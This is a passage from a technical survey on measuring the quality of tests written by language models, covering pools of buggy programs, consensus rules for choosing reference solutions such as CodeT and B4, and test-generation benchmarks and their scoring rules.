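Every program with B1's mistake and no other has the pattern 1010, no matter how it is written. But the patterns distinguish two bugs only if at least one test gives different results for them. Without the test for 2000, B2 and B3 would have the same pattern and count as one bug.

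Luo and colleagues then compute the rank of the table, the largest number of linearly independent rows. M1's row is the sum of B1's and B2's, so the rank is 3. The rank also limits how many tests are needed to tell these programs apart. A table of rank 3 has three independent columns, such as 1900, 2000 and 2400, and every other column is a combination of those, so two programs with the same results on these three tests have the same results on all four. This holds only for programs in the table. A new program that was wrong only for 2100 would pass all three tests.

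For each problem, the researchers keep as many wrong programs as the rank, choosing ones whose failures overlap as little as possible. In the leap-year table, this method would keep B1, B2 and B3 and drop M1. Dropping M1 is a little arbitrary, because M1 is a single wrong operator and not a combination of the other two mistakes. The resulting benchmark, TC-Bench, has 9,347 wrong programs for 877 problems, less than 2% of those the researchers started with.

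The selection changes the scores greatly. On 100 of the problems, the tests that one method produced with Claude 4 rejected nearly 100% of all wrong programs but just over 50% of the selected ones. A random sample of 20 wrong programs per problem gave almost the same scores as the full set, because it keeps the common mistakes in proportion.

Removing duplicates only partly explains the lower score. Luo and colleagues also discarded programs that failed more than 80% of the official tests, and problems with fewer than five independent patterns. They kept only C++ programs that gave wrong answers, not ones that were merely too slow. TC-Bench is a deliberately hard pool, so a suite that scores 50% on it wouldn't necessarily miss half of a typical model's wrong solutions.

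### Where wrong programs come from

The table compares five sources of wrong programs.

| Source | Who made the errors | Why the programs count as wrong | What the pool leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest submissions | Human contestants | They fail the official tests | Bugs that the official tests miss |
| Hacked submissions | Human contestants | They passed the contest's tests, but another contestant found an input that breaks them | Bugs that no contestant looked for or found |
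| Sampled answers | Models trying to solve the task | They fail trusted tests or disagree with a reference solution | Errors typical of other models and of people |
| Bugs written on instruction | Models told to write faulty code | They fail trusted tests | Mistakes that come from misunderstanding the task |
| Targets of an attacking agent | Human contestants, in *CodeHacker* | They fail the official tests but pass a weaker suite | Bugs that the weaker suite already catches, and any that the agent can't expose |

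Hacked submissions come from Codeforces, a contest site that lets contestants attack each other's programs. An attacker looks for an input that breaks a program that has already passed the contest's tests. The site checks the attempt, for example by comparing the program's output with that of a trusted solution, and the attacker loses points if the attempt fails. *Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) found 393,382 successful attacks among about a million attempts. The site's data shortens very long inputs, so the researchers had to drop 104,765 attacks that could not be reproduced. This probably removed many attacks on slow programs, which often need the largest input allowed.

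The remaining 288,617 attacks cover 5,578 problems, but the dataset includes source code for only 2,196 of the broken programs, matched from a collection published in 2018. It therefore provides many difficult test inputs but far fewer buggy programs. Hort and Moonen also warn that passing the contest's tests means little if those tests were weak, so some of the attacks may be easy.

Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, built a smaller pool called REFUTE from the same site. For each problem, they took a hacked submission if there was one, and otherwise favored programs that had passed many tests before failing. They removed 58 of the 403 selected programs (14%) because randomly generated inputs could break them within a minute.

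Another 21 programs contained deliberate bugs. Each gave a wrong answer only if the input included one particular, unlikely number. Perhaps the contestants who wrote them wanted to tempt others into attacks that would fail. No reasonable suite written without access to the code would catch such a bug. An expert removed these programs by hand, leaving 324. In early 2025, the best models could break fewer than 9% of the remaining programs, even when they could read and run the faulty code.

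Model-written pools contain many more easy bugs. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) collected 73,785 faulty programs from five models and found that almost any test would expose 43,272 of them. A suite that caught only those would score 59%. The researchers removed these easy bugs and kept only the hardest remaining fault for each task, which left 6,066. Suites built to maximize branch coverage triggered only 38.9% of these faults, and their assertions caught just 1% to 2%, largely because the models wrote the tests for the faulty code.

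A pool of buggy programs written by one model in one language is likely to leave out mistakes that are common elsewhere. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, classified 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed, written by seven models, and found that the kinds of error varied strongly between models and programming languages. Mistakes in programs that run but give wrong answers may not vary in the same way.

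Researchers can also create bugs deliberately. Single-change mutants are the oldest example, and a model can write more elaborate bugs if told to produce code that looks right but is subtly wrong. This gives researchers control over the number and location of the bugs, but the model's bugs are then deliberate imitations of mistakes rather than mistakes it made while trying to write correct code.

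### Attacking programs that slipped through

The agent in *CodeHacker* looks for bugs in human submissions instead of creating them. It starts with submissions that a dataset's tests accept and the official tests reject, and looks for inputs that make them fail. It reads the program, runs it on small inputs to check for suspected bugs, and then writes code that generates the attack. An attack succeeds only if a validator confirms that the input is within the problem's limits, the standard solution handles it correctly, and the target program fails.

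The agent broke 64.83% of its targets with DeepSeek V3.2 as its model and 51.40% with GPT-5-Mini. DeepSeek's rate fell to 23.76% with step-by-step reasoning turned off. A pool of only the programs the agent can break would therefore leave out at least a third of the candidates, probably including the most difficult.

The researchers added the successful attacks to the tests of CodeContests+ for 2,000 problems. The fault-detection rate rose from about 85% to 96%, while the share of correct programs accepted fell by less than 0.3 percentage points. However, the agent had designed the attacks to break wrong programs from the same dataset, so the added tests would probably catch a smaller share of unseen wrong programs.

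If a kind of bug is rare in the pool, missing it entirely barely changes the overall success rate. For example, some programs compare long texts by computing a short number from each, called a hash, and fail if two different texts have the same hash. One component of the agent constructs such pairs of texts. Only about 0.4% of the submissions were vulnerable, but the component broke all of them. Removing it lowers the overall success rate only from 51.4% to 51.0%, even though this entire kind of bug then goes uncaught.

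### SAGA and the case for human errors

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, argue that pools of buggy programs should contain human errors. They found that suites built mainly from model-generated data missed far more bugs in human-written programs than in model-written ones. The models' error patterns were tightly clustered, while the human ones were spread out. A pool of only model errors would therefore make these suites look better than they are.

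Part of the difference may be that the human bugs were harder to catch, since many of the model bugs in Hamidi and colleagues' study were trivial. But model-made suites also miss model errors. Ma and colleagues took model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a site with its own tests. LeetCode's tests found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones.

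The researchers collected 1,840 contest problems with an average of about 37 wrong human submissions each, and measured suites in two ways:

- The detection rate is the fault-detection rate under another name.
- Verifier accuracy is the share of problems for which the suite rejects every known wrong program.

Their own system, SAGA, uses human solutions to guide a model. It shows the model ten correct solutions to a problem so it can work out which special cases the programmers handled. It also pairs a contestant's correct solution with the same person's last failed attempt, and the model looks for inputs on which the two behave differently. The model then writes scripts that generate test inputs and check that they are legal, and a trusted solution supplies the expected outputs.

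The table gives results for 50 tests per problem on 270 recent problems. In TestChain, a model writes both the inputs and the expected outputs. EvalPlus makes small changes to existing inputs. TCGCoder-7B is a small model trained on SAGA's output.

| Method | Detection rate | Verifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TestChain | 68.31% | 11.88% |
| EvalPlus | 71.12% | 15.15% |
| Random inputs | 81.07% | 16.72% |
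| SAGA, correct solutions only | 88.00% | 26.05% |
| TCGCoder-7B | 89.44% | 29.11% |
| SAGA | 90.62% | 32.58% |

SAGA rejects more than nine in ten wrong programs, but at least one gets through on two-thirds of the problems. These problems have about 41 wrong programs each. If SAGA's misses were spread at random, it would reject all 41 on fewer than 2% of the problems. It does so on 33%, so the misses must be concentrated on certain problems.

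Verifier accuracy also depends on the size of the pool, because adding a wrong program can lower it but never raise it. Equally good suites will therefore have different verifier accuracies on datasets with different numbers of wrong programs per problem.

SAGA has an advantage over the other methods because it learns from wrong submissions to the same problems on which it is scored, so it may have effectively seen some of the bugs it catches. The version that uses only correct solutions avoids this problem and still beats random inputs by 7 points on detection and 9 on verifier accuracy.

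### Why more tests of the same kind stop helping

Ma and colleagues also explain why generating more tests eventually stops raising the detection rate. Their derivation has five steps.

1. Let *p* be the average probability that one test catches a wrong program. If *n* tests were independent, they would all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The detection rate would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches 100% as *n* grows.
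2. Tests from one generator tend to catch the same programs. Let ρ be the average correlation between the results of two tests. The number of tests that catch the program then has a variance of about *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]. Each of the *n* tests contributes *p*(1 − *p*), and each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρ*p*(1 − *p*).
3. For independent tests the variance would be just *np*(1 − *p*). The extra factor measures how much the tests repeat each other, and dividing *n* by it gives the effective number of independent tests, *m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).
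4. Replacing *n* with *m* in the first formula gives a detection rate of about 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ.
5. As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/ρ. The detection rate therefore levels off at about 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/ρ).

With *p* = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, for example, 10 tests are equivalent to about 5 independent ones and catch 69% of wrong programs. Fifty tests are equivalent to 8.5 independent ones and catch 85%. No number of tests is equivalent to more than 10 independent ones, so a suite can catch at most 89% of wrong programs.

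The experiments showed this kind of levelling off. On problems from the contest site AtCoder, 100 random tests caught 82.85% of wrong programs, while 50 of SAGA's tests caught about 94%.

Ma and colleagues call the formula an approximate upper bound, and it can be wrong in either direction, because *p* and ρ don't fully determine how often every test misses. Consider two invented pools and a generator that draws inputs at random:

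- In pool A, half the programs fail on 10% of the inputs, and the other half fail on 30%.
- In pool B, 80% of the programs fail on 25% of the inputs, and the other 20% fail only on inputs that the generator never produces.

Both pools have *p* = 0.2 and ρ = 0.0625, so the formula gives a ceiling of 97% for each. But enough random tests will catch every program in pool A, while no number of them will catch more than 80% of pool B. A true ceiling comes from programs that the generator can't expose, and getting past it takes a different kind of input.

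An experiment by Ma and colleagues supports this. On Codeforces problems, they averaged verifier accuracy over suites of up to 50 random tests. The average was 0.20 for tests from DeepSeek-V3, 0.17 for tests from Qwen2.5-72B, and 0.26 for a mixture of the two.

### Sampled bugs and bugs written on instruction

A pool of buggy programs can also be used to train a test writer. *ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to write one test when given a task and a buggy program. Its main measure is the attack rate, the share of tests that are valid and make the buggy program fail.

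During training, ATGen replaces buggy programs with ones whose bugs are harder to catch. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, supplies a new program that passes the test writer's latest test but fails the human-written tests. In "adaptive" mode, ATGen replaces a program only when the test writer has caught its bug, and in "unconditional" mode it does so every time.

Li and colleagues compared two ways of getting the new programs. In the first, they had GPT-4o-mini try to solve the task several times and kept an attempt that happened to be wrong in the required way. In the second, they told it to write a program with a hidden flaw.

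| Source of new bugs | Attack rate, adaptive | Attack rate, unconditional |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled from ordinary attempts | 36.22% | 34.57% |
| Written on instruction | 32.71% | 30.73% |

Training on sampled bugs produced a better test writer in both modes. The same model trained without any new bugs had an attack rate of 34.02%, so training on bugs written on instruction seems to have made the model worse. In adaptive mode, the model trained on bugs written on instruction gave the correct expected output slightly more often, 76.28% of the time against 74.09%. The researchers suggest that these bugs were hard to learn from and that the model mainly optimized the easier part of its reward.

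The test set has 911 buggy programs, so a gap of three or four points could partly be chance. The programs are also ordinary attempts by GPT-4o-mini, so they contain the same kind of bugs as the sampled training pool. The experiment therefore gives some support for training on bugs like the ones the test writer will face, but it doesn't show that sampled bugs would also prepare a test writer better for errors made by humans or a stronger model.

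### How a pool goes stale

As models improve, they stop making the mistakes that fill an older pool. In the example of 100 wrong programs, suppose a new model no longer makes the easy mistake but still makes the 20 subtle ones. The suite that catches only the easy bug still scores 80% on the old pool, but it now accepts all of the new model's wrong answers, up from one in five.

Figures in *CodeHacker* allow a rough check of whether this happens. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 83.3% of the benchmark's problems according to the original tests, and 81.6% with the agent's attacks added. If the added tests are right, 18.4% of its answers were wrong, and the original tests had accepted about 9% of those wrong answers (1.7 points). With reasoning turned off, the model got 40.3% wrong, and the original tests had accepted about 5% of those (2.2 points). The original tests thus missed a larger share of the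 mistakes when the model was stronger. The gap between other pairs of models is smaller. GPT-5-Mini's figure is 7%, about the same as that of Qwen3-32B without reasoning, a much weaker model.

Finding new wrong programs for the pool gets harder as the test writer improves. When Li and colleagues allowed GPT-4o-mini up to 10 attempts to produce a suitable wrong program, 17.1% of the training programs were new, harder ones. The share rose to 23.0% with 20 attempts, but only to 23.7% with 30. A code model that stays the same eventually stops making new mistakes, so new wrong programs have to come from other models or other people. Sinha and colleagues plan to keep adding submissions from recent contests to REFUTE.

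Scores on a refreshed pool also can't be compared directly with earlier scores. If a suite scored 90% on last year's pool and a newer suite scores 80% on this year's, the newer one may still be better. As with mutants, a fair comparison requires running both suites on the same programs.

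## Can a suite be scored without a trusted correct solution?

Validity, fault-detection rate and mutation score all require knowing which programs are correct, and this is unknown when a model writes both the program and its tests. Researchers have instead looked for agreement among many sampled programs and tests, kept the expected output that a model gives most often, or trained a second model to predict what would happen if the test ran.

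### The pass matrix

Suppose a model writes several programs and several tests for the same task, and we run every program on every test. The results form a pass matrix, with a row for each program and a column for each test, where 1 is a pass and 0 is a failure. The matrix below covers ten leap-year programs. Three are correct, six are copies of B1, which omits the century rule, and one is a copy of B2, which treats no century year as a leap year. The tests are the four in S2 plus S3's mistaken test for 2100.

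| Programs | 2024 True | 2023 False | 1900 False | 2000 True | 2100 True |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 copies of B1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 copy of B2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In practice we would see only the ones and zeros, without the labels on the left. A selection rule uses them to choose which programs to trust, and the chosen programs then take the place of the reference solution. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroCoder*, compare three rules:

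- MaxPass chooses the programs that pass the most tests.
- CodeT groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests, then multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass. The group with the highest product wins.
- B4 (no relation to the bugs B1 and B2) uses the same groups but scores each one by probability. It supposes that the group's programs are the only correct ones and that the tests they pass are the only valid ones, and calculates how well this fits the rest of the matrix.

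Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *B4*, derive the last rule from Bayes' theorem. For *N* programs and *M* tests, the score of a group of *x* programs that pass *y* tests is

Beta(*n*₁ + 1, *w*₁ − *n*₁ + 1) × Beta(*n*₀ + 1, *w*₀ − *n*₀ + β) × Beta(*x* + α, *N* − *x* + 1) × Beta(*y* + α, *M* − *y* + 1),

where Beta(*p*, *q*) is the integral of *t*^(*p*−1)(1 − *t*)^(*q*−1) from 0 to 1. The programs outside the group count as wrong. Pairing each of them with each test that the group passes gives *w*₁ results, of which *n*₁ are passes. Pairing them with the tests that the group fails gives *w*₀ results, of which *n*₀ are passes. A high α favours large groups. A high β penalises a group if many supposedly wrong programs pass supposedly invalid tests, because a wrong program can pass an invalid test only by making the same mistake.

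The next table shows which programs each rule chooses when α = 1,000 and β = 10,000, a setting from Chen and colleagues' experiments.

| Tests in the matrix | MaxPass | CodeT | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2 (all valid) | correct, 4 passes to 3 | B1, 18 to 12 | correct |
| S3 (2024, 2023 and the mistaken 2100) | B1, 3 passes to 2 | B1, 18 to 8 | B1 |
| All five | tie, 4 passes each | B1, 24 to 12 | B1 |

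With only valid tests, CodeT still chooses B1 because B1 has twice as many copies. B4 avoids this mistake because it treats wrong programs passing an invalid test as very unlikely. If B1 were right, the 1900 test would be invalid, and all four of the other programs, which pass it, would be wrong. But adding the mistaken test changes B4's choice, because six wrong programs then pass an invalid test. This happens when a model misreads the task the same way in its programs and its tests.

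With B1 as the reference, S3 appears to have 100% validity because all three of its tests pass. S2 appears to have only 75% because its test for 1900 fails. The true figures are 67% for S3 and 100% for S2. Filtering out the "invalid" tests would remove the only test in S2 that catches the majority's bug, and a mutation score would use mutants of B1, which has that bug.

### When is agreement evidence of correctness?

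Agreement is good evidence if mistakes are independent, because correct programs then behave alike while wrong ones differ. Chen and colleagues prove that MaxPass becomes more accurate as the number of valid tests grows, but less accurate as the number of wrong programs grows, since each one might pass by luck. Sampling more programs improves CodeT only if correct ones are common enough. If they are too rare, a larger sample makes CodeT more likely to choose a group of wrong programs.

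The proofs assume that errors in programs and tests are independent, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a misread problem can violate this assumption. Using five models on HumanEval, they measured how often wrong programs passed invalid tests and found rates close to zero for most problems. But HumanEval's problems are short and fairly clear, so models are less likely to misread them.

The rules do help select correct programs. On HumanEval problems, 39.2% of the programs written by Codex, an early OpenAI code model, were correct. Selecting programs with MaxPass raised this share to 57.8%, with CodeT to 71.7%, and with the best version of B4 to 73.1%. On the competition problems in APPS, the share rose from 7.9% to 16.8%, 17.3% and 25.2%, respectively. Even the best of these rules therefore selected a wrong program about three times out of four on APPS, and such a program would be a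 poor reference for judging tests.

Those percentages also leave out problems for which every program or no program was correct. Problems with no correct program can be common. *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection* (Cai, 2026) examined 1,345 pass matrices from a system built on a small model. For 774 of them, none of the 16 programs passed the held-out tests, so any reference chosen from those programs would have been wrong. For another 156, at least two programs that passed the held-out tests had different results on the generated tests. B4's model doesn't allow correct programs to differ in this way, but there were few held-out tests, so some of these programs may have been wrong.

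More exact arithmetic doesn't help much. Cai recalculated B4's choices by a more exact method, and none of the 4,035 comparisons at the default settings changed. Cai's preprint, which relied heavily on an AI assistant, also contains a short proof that some matrices are impossible to interpret. Here is a version with two tests and rounded numbers:

- In one situation, both tests are valid. 96% of the programs are correct and pass both, while wrong programs pass each test half the time.
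- In the other, both tests are invalid. Only 1% of the programs are correct, and these fail both tests, while wrong programs pass each test 99% of the time.

In both situations, 97% of programs pass both tests, and the other three combinations of results have a probability of 1% each. No rule that uses only the matrix can tell these situations apart. The second is far less likely under B4's assumptions, but those assumptions don't come from the matrix. Telling the situations apart requires outside information, such as one trusted example of a correct result.

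### Consensus as a training signal

ZeroCoder trains a model on the pass matrix alone. One model writes eight programs and eight tests for each task, and a selection rule chooses a group of programs. Each program in the group earns a reward of 1. To reward the tests, ZeroCoder picks one program from the group at random and makes mutants of it. A test that runs earns

(1 if it passes on the chosen program, otherwise 0) + λ × (share of the mutants on which it fails),

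where λ rises from 1 to 1.5 during training.

Fan and colleagues checked the choices on 300 training problems by running the selected programs on the official tests. With fixed rules, the share of wrong selections fluctuated and sometimes rose, which they attribute to the model changing until it no longer fit the rules' assumptions. Their remedy, DyB4, tries 80 combinations of α and β before each training step and keeps the one that works best on ten problems with trusted solutions and tests. It therefore still needs a few trusted solutions.

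The table shows the tests written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B after training, checked against reference solutions. The mutation score here is the average share of mutants that a single test kills, so it is lower than a whole suite's score would be.

| Selection rule | Valid tests, LiveCodeBench | Mutation score, LiveCodeBench | Valid tests, MBPP | Mutation score, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 84.4% | 6.2% | 69.1% | 14.6% |
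| MaxPass | 74.1% | 18.9% | 72.0% | 37.3% |
| CodeT | 91.3% | 15.2% | 72.5% | 36.8% |
| B4, β = 10,000 | 75.2% | 20.1% | 69.6% | 36.5% |
| B4, β = 100,000 | 68.4% | 20.1% | 70.9% | 35.7% |
| DyB4, with ten trusted problems | 85.8% | 18.0% | 74.1% | 38.6% |

Every rule raised the mutation score, but three of the four fixed rules lowered validity on LiveCodeBench. When a rule selects a wrong program, a test that matches that program earns the full reward for validity, which could explain the lower validity.

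The reward formula could be another cause. As published, it counts the mutants a test kills even if the test fails on the chosen program. By the end of training, a test that always fails would receive a reward of 1.5, and a valid test would have to kill more than a third of the mutants to receive more. The training code may include a check that the formula omits.

Despite this, the programs improved. The model's average score on code-writing benchmarks rose from 34.7% to between 35.1% and 39.8% with the fixed rules, and to 42.2% with DyB4. Training with trusted solutions and tests for every problem gave 43.2%.

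### Keeping the most frequent answer

ConVerTest, the system that Taherkhani and colleagues published in February 2026, applies agreement within a single test before comparing tests with programs. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes test stubs, each with an input and a function call but no expected result.
2. It completes each stub several times, and ConVerTest keeps the most frequent completion. This is called self-consistency.
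3. Separately, the model writes candidate programs, questions its own drafts and revises them.
4. ConVerTest runs all the programs on all the tests and groups the programs as CodeT does. It scores each group by the number of tests passed times the square root of the number of programs, takes a program from the best group as the reference, and discards the tests that fail on it.

Self-consistency removes occasional slips but reinforces a mistake that the model usually makes. Suppose the model independently completes the 2100 stub 11 times. If it writes True, the wrong answer, 20% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 1% of the time. If it writes True 60% of the time, the majority is wrong about 75% of the time. Self-consistency estimates the model's most common answer, which is right only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

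The square root in step 4 gives less weight to large groups, but B1 still outscores the correct programs in the leap-year example, even with S2's valid tests. B1 scores 3 × √6 ≈ 7.3, and the correct programs score 4 × √3 ≈ 6.9.

The table shows results on difficult problems from BigCodeBench, where programs call many libraries, and on the 161 problems of LBPP (Less Basic Python Problems). The arrows go from tests written in one step, to tests after self-consistency, to tests after the filter in step 4. The last column is a rough calculation from the other figures.

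| Benchmark and model | Validity | Line coverage | Mutation score | Valid tests kept by the filter | Invalid tests removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, Gemma | 35 → 51 → 90% | 54 → 82 → 81% | 64 → 74 → 72% | 90% | 90% |
| BigCodeBench, Qwen3-Coder | 62 → 76 → 91% | 81 → 88 → 87% | 57 → 67 → 67% | 91% | 70% |
| BigCodeBench, GPT-5-Mini | 61 → 72 → 86% | 72 → 89 → 87% | 50 → 63 → 61% | 95% | 60% |
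| LBPP, Gemma | 38 → 53 → 84% | 60 → 76 → 74% | 44 → 57 → 55% | 89% | 80% |
| LBPP, Qwen3-Coder | 54 → 73 → 88% | 85 → 94 → 93% | 70 → 85 → 85% | 93% | 65% |
| LBPP, GPT-5-Mini | 70 → 77 → 84% | 71 → 91 → 91% | 49 → 67 → 65% | 96% | 40% |

The final validity figure is also the filter's precision, and the share of valid tests it kept is its recall. Filtering lowered coverage and mutation score by at most two points each. Part of the earlier gain in both came from writing the stubs first, which let the model generate more varied inputs.

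Precision and recall don't show how much the filter's success at removing invalid tests varies. It removed about 90% of Gemma's invalid tests on BigCodeBench but only about 40% of GPT-5-Mini's on LBPP. Perhaps a better model makes fewer random slips, so more of its remaining mistakes are misreadings that its programs share. ConVerTest can't detect these by itself. Every test that survives the filter passes on the chosen program, so the final suites are 100% valid by the system's own standard.

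The quality of the programs matters too. When the researchers skipped the self-questioning in step 3, the filter discarded more valid tests for every model and benchmark. Coverage fell by 2 to 7 points and mutation score by 3 to 6.

### Predicting the result without running the test

In *RM-RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) train a model to evaluate a test from its text, with the aim of saving time. Given a source file, the existing test file and one new test, the model predicts whether the tests will compile and run successfully with the new one added, whether line coverage will rise, and whether the mutation score will rise. A version with 22 billion parameters labelled all the samples in under three hours, whereas building and running everything took several days.

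The dataset has 22,285 samples in Java, Python and Go. People wrote some of the tests, and an older Qwen model wrote most of them. The researchers ran every sample to get the true results. The best predictor, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, had F1 scores of 0.69 for successful runs, 0.76 for coverage and 0.63 for mutation score on projects outside its training data. Without fine-tuning, the same model scored 0.62, 0.60 and 0.56.

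The predictor did worse on tests from six other models, most of them newer. A version trained to predict the size of each increase generalized best, but its F1 for coverage still fell from 0.74 to between 0.57 and 0.61, depending on the language. Its F1 for successful runs fell from 0.68 to between 0.61 and 0.64. Missing dependencies and duplicated definitions were especially hard to detect.

Bruches and colleagues call a test useful if it runs successfully and raises coverage or mutation score. They compared the predicted share of useful tests with the share they found by running the tests.

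| Model that wrote the tests | Useful when run | Predicted useful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36% | 33% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30% | 29% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 30% | 27% |
| Devstral-small | 10% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 9% | 17% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8% | 27% |

The predictor rates Gemini's tests as highly as Qwen3-Coder's, although Qwen3-Coder's were useful nearly four times as often. The close match for GPT-5 is partly luck, because errors in different languages cancel out. The predictor underestimates the share of useful tests in Go (41% predicted, 67% actual) and overestimates it in Java (27% predicted, 7% actual). The researchers have not yet used the predictor as a reward in reinforcement learning.

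RM-RF also doesn't remove the need for a correct program. It was trained on tests that ran on each project's existing code, so its estimates depend on that code being correct. Hardening tests have the same weakness.

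## What do benchmarks of test-writing models measure?

A benchmark scores the tests that several models write for the same code. The scores depend on choices that the headline number doesn't show, such as how to treat a suite with one invalid test. These choices can change the models' ranking.

The main benchmarks differ most in how much code the model has to test. *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces UnLeakedTestBench, a set of 3,909 single Python functions, each with roughly nine or more decision points. TestGenEval (Jain, Synnaeve and Rozière, 2025) uses whole files from large Python projects, and the model writes a complete test file or adds to an existing one. *TAM-Eval* (Bruches, Alperovich and colleagues, 2026) also uses files, but some tasks involve repairing broken tests or updating old ones. *MultiFileTest*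 (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) has 60 projects of 2 to 15 files each, and *SWE-Mutation* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses entire repositories. In *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), instead of unit tests, the model writes a verifier, a program that checks whether an AI agent has completed a task correctly.

| Benchmark | Code and languages | What the model sees | Measures | Denominator | Best result |
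|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnLeakedTestBench | One function; Python | The function and the model's earlier tests | Valid tests, coverage, mutation score | Five tests for each of 3,909 functions | 21.6% valid tests (Gemma 3 27B) |
| MultiFileTest | Small project; Python, Java, JavaScript | The whole project | Suites that run, valid tests, coverage | 20 projects per language | 77% valid tests in Python (Gemini 3 Pro) |
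| TAM-Eval | One file; Python, Java, Go | The file, its current tests and errors from failed attempts | Pass rate, gains in line coverage and mutation score | 1,539 tasks | 42.4% pass rate, gains of 20.8 and 11.7 points (GPT-5) |
| SWE-Mutation | Repository; Python and nine other languages | The repository, a problem and a path for the tests | Verified reproduction, detection of mutants | All tasks; all mutants | 40.4% and 71.7% on new Python suites (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
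| VerifierBench | Agent task; tool calls, application states, code changes | The instruction and the environment | Acceptance of valid solutions, rejection of wrong ones | 222 tasks, equally weighted | 66.2 out of 100 (Claude Opus 4.8) |

Apart from VerifierBench, these results come from models released in 2025, so low scores are weak evidence about what current models can do. Coverage and mutation score can give some indication of how well tests detect real bugs, as Zhao and colleagues found, if the code under test can be assumed correct and the goal is regression testing.

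The UnLeakedTestBench abstract gives averages for 12 open models of 45.10% statement coverage, 30.22% branch coverage, a 40.21% mutation score and 41.32% "accuracy", meaning the share of tests that are valid. But the detailed results put average accuracy at 12.57%. In those results, 41.32% is one model's line coverage, so the abstract's accuracy figure is probably a copying mistake.

### How the scoring rule changes the ranking

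Suppose two models each write one suite for each of ten tasks, and every task has ten mutants.

- Model X writes long suites. On four tasks, all its tests are valid and kill nine mutants. On the other six, one test is invalid and the valid ones kill eight mutants.
- Model Y writes short suites. On nine tasks, all its tests are valid and kill six mutants. On the tenth, the suite doesn't run.

Here are their mutation scores under four rules.

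| Rule | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Drop invalid tests and average over all ten tasks | 84% | 54% |
| Give a suite zero if any test is invalid | 36% | 54% |
| Average only over suites that run and are fully valid | 90% | 60% |
| Count every failure as a kill, without checking validity | 96% | 64% |

The right rule depends on how the tests will be used. Dropping invalid tests makes sense if a reference solution will be available to filter them out. If the suites have to grade programs without this filtering, giving zero to invalid suites is more realistic, because Model X's suites would reject every correct program on six of the ten tasks.

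Averaging only over valid suites compares the models on different tasks, four for Model X and nine for Model Y. A model that produces valid suites only for easy code can therefore get a high score. A fairer version would use only the tasks where both models produced a valid suite, and report how many tasks that leaves out. The last rule rewards mistakes, since a suite that never runs gets 100%.

MultiFileTest gives a suite that fails to run zero for validity and coverage. Gemini 3 Pro leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Python, with 77% valid tests to 64%. But Gemini's suites ran on 85% of the projects and Claude's on 70%. Dividing each model's validity score by its share gives the average validity of the suites that ran, which is about 91% for both models. Gemini's lead therefore comes almost entirely from producing more suites that run.

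Wang, Xia and colleagues also had doctoral students repair mechanical errors, such as wrong import paths, without changing the tests' logic or assertions. The repairs averaged two to six lines per project. Claude then led Gemini in Python by 92% to 90%, and in Java Gemini dropped from first place to third. CodeQwen1.5, a small open model, changed the most. None of its Java suites ran at first, but after the repairs 60% of its tests were valid, about the same as for GPT-4 Turbo. Small gaps in these rankings mean little because there were only 20 projects per language, so each project accounts for five percentage points.

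A model that can run its tests may be able to make such repairs itself. Gemini raised its share of valid Python tests from 77% to 91% when given the error messages from its tests. Weaker models did not always benefit. CodeLlama's share fell from 16% to zero, partly because it tended to write instructions for fixing the tests instead of fixing them.

It can be hard to tell which rule produced a published score. Huang and colleagues define a mutant as killed only if the suite passes on the original function and fails on the mutant. When each model wrote one test per function, 12.69% of the tests were valid on average. If invalid tests killed nothing, the average mutation score over all functions could not exceed 12.69%, but the paper reports 20.32%. The score may be higher because the researchers left out functions without a valid test or counted some invalid tests as killing mutants.

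### What an average can hide

TAM-Eval measures improvement, so its scores depend on the starting point. A suite that already covers 90% of a file can gain at most 10 percentage points, while one written from scratch starts at zero. The mix of tasks therefore affects the average gain. Bruches, Alperovich and colleagues found the largest gains when models wrote new suites and very small ones when models extended existing suites.

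The programming language matters even more. These are GPT-5's results after up to three attempts per task.

| Language | Tasks | Pass rate | Gain in line coverage | Gain in mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 602 | 67.8% | 38.8 points | 28.1 points |
| Java | 495 | 29.3% | 8.1 points | 1.9 points |
| Python | 442 | 20.4% | 9.2 points | 0.5 points |

When languages are weighted by their number of tasks, Go accounts for about 94% of GPT-5's average gain of 11.7 points in mutation score. Without the Go tasks, the average gain would have been little more than one point. In Python, the smaller GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better than GPT-5 on all three measures.

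Scores also depend on how many attempts a benchmark allows. GPT-5's overall pass rate was 30.7% on the first attempt and 42.4% after three.

### Have the models already seen the tests?

Models learn from public code, which includes tests. If a model has memorized the tests for a function, its score doesn't measure how well it can test unfamiliar code. This problem is called contamination.

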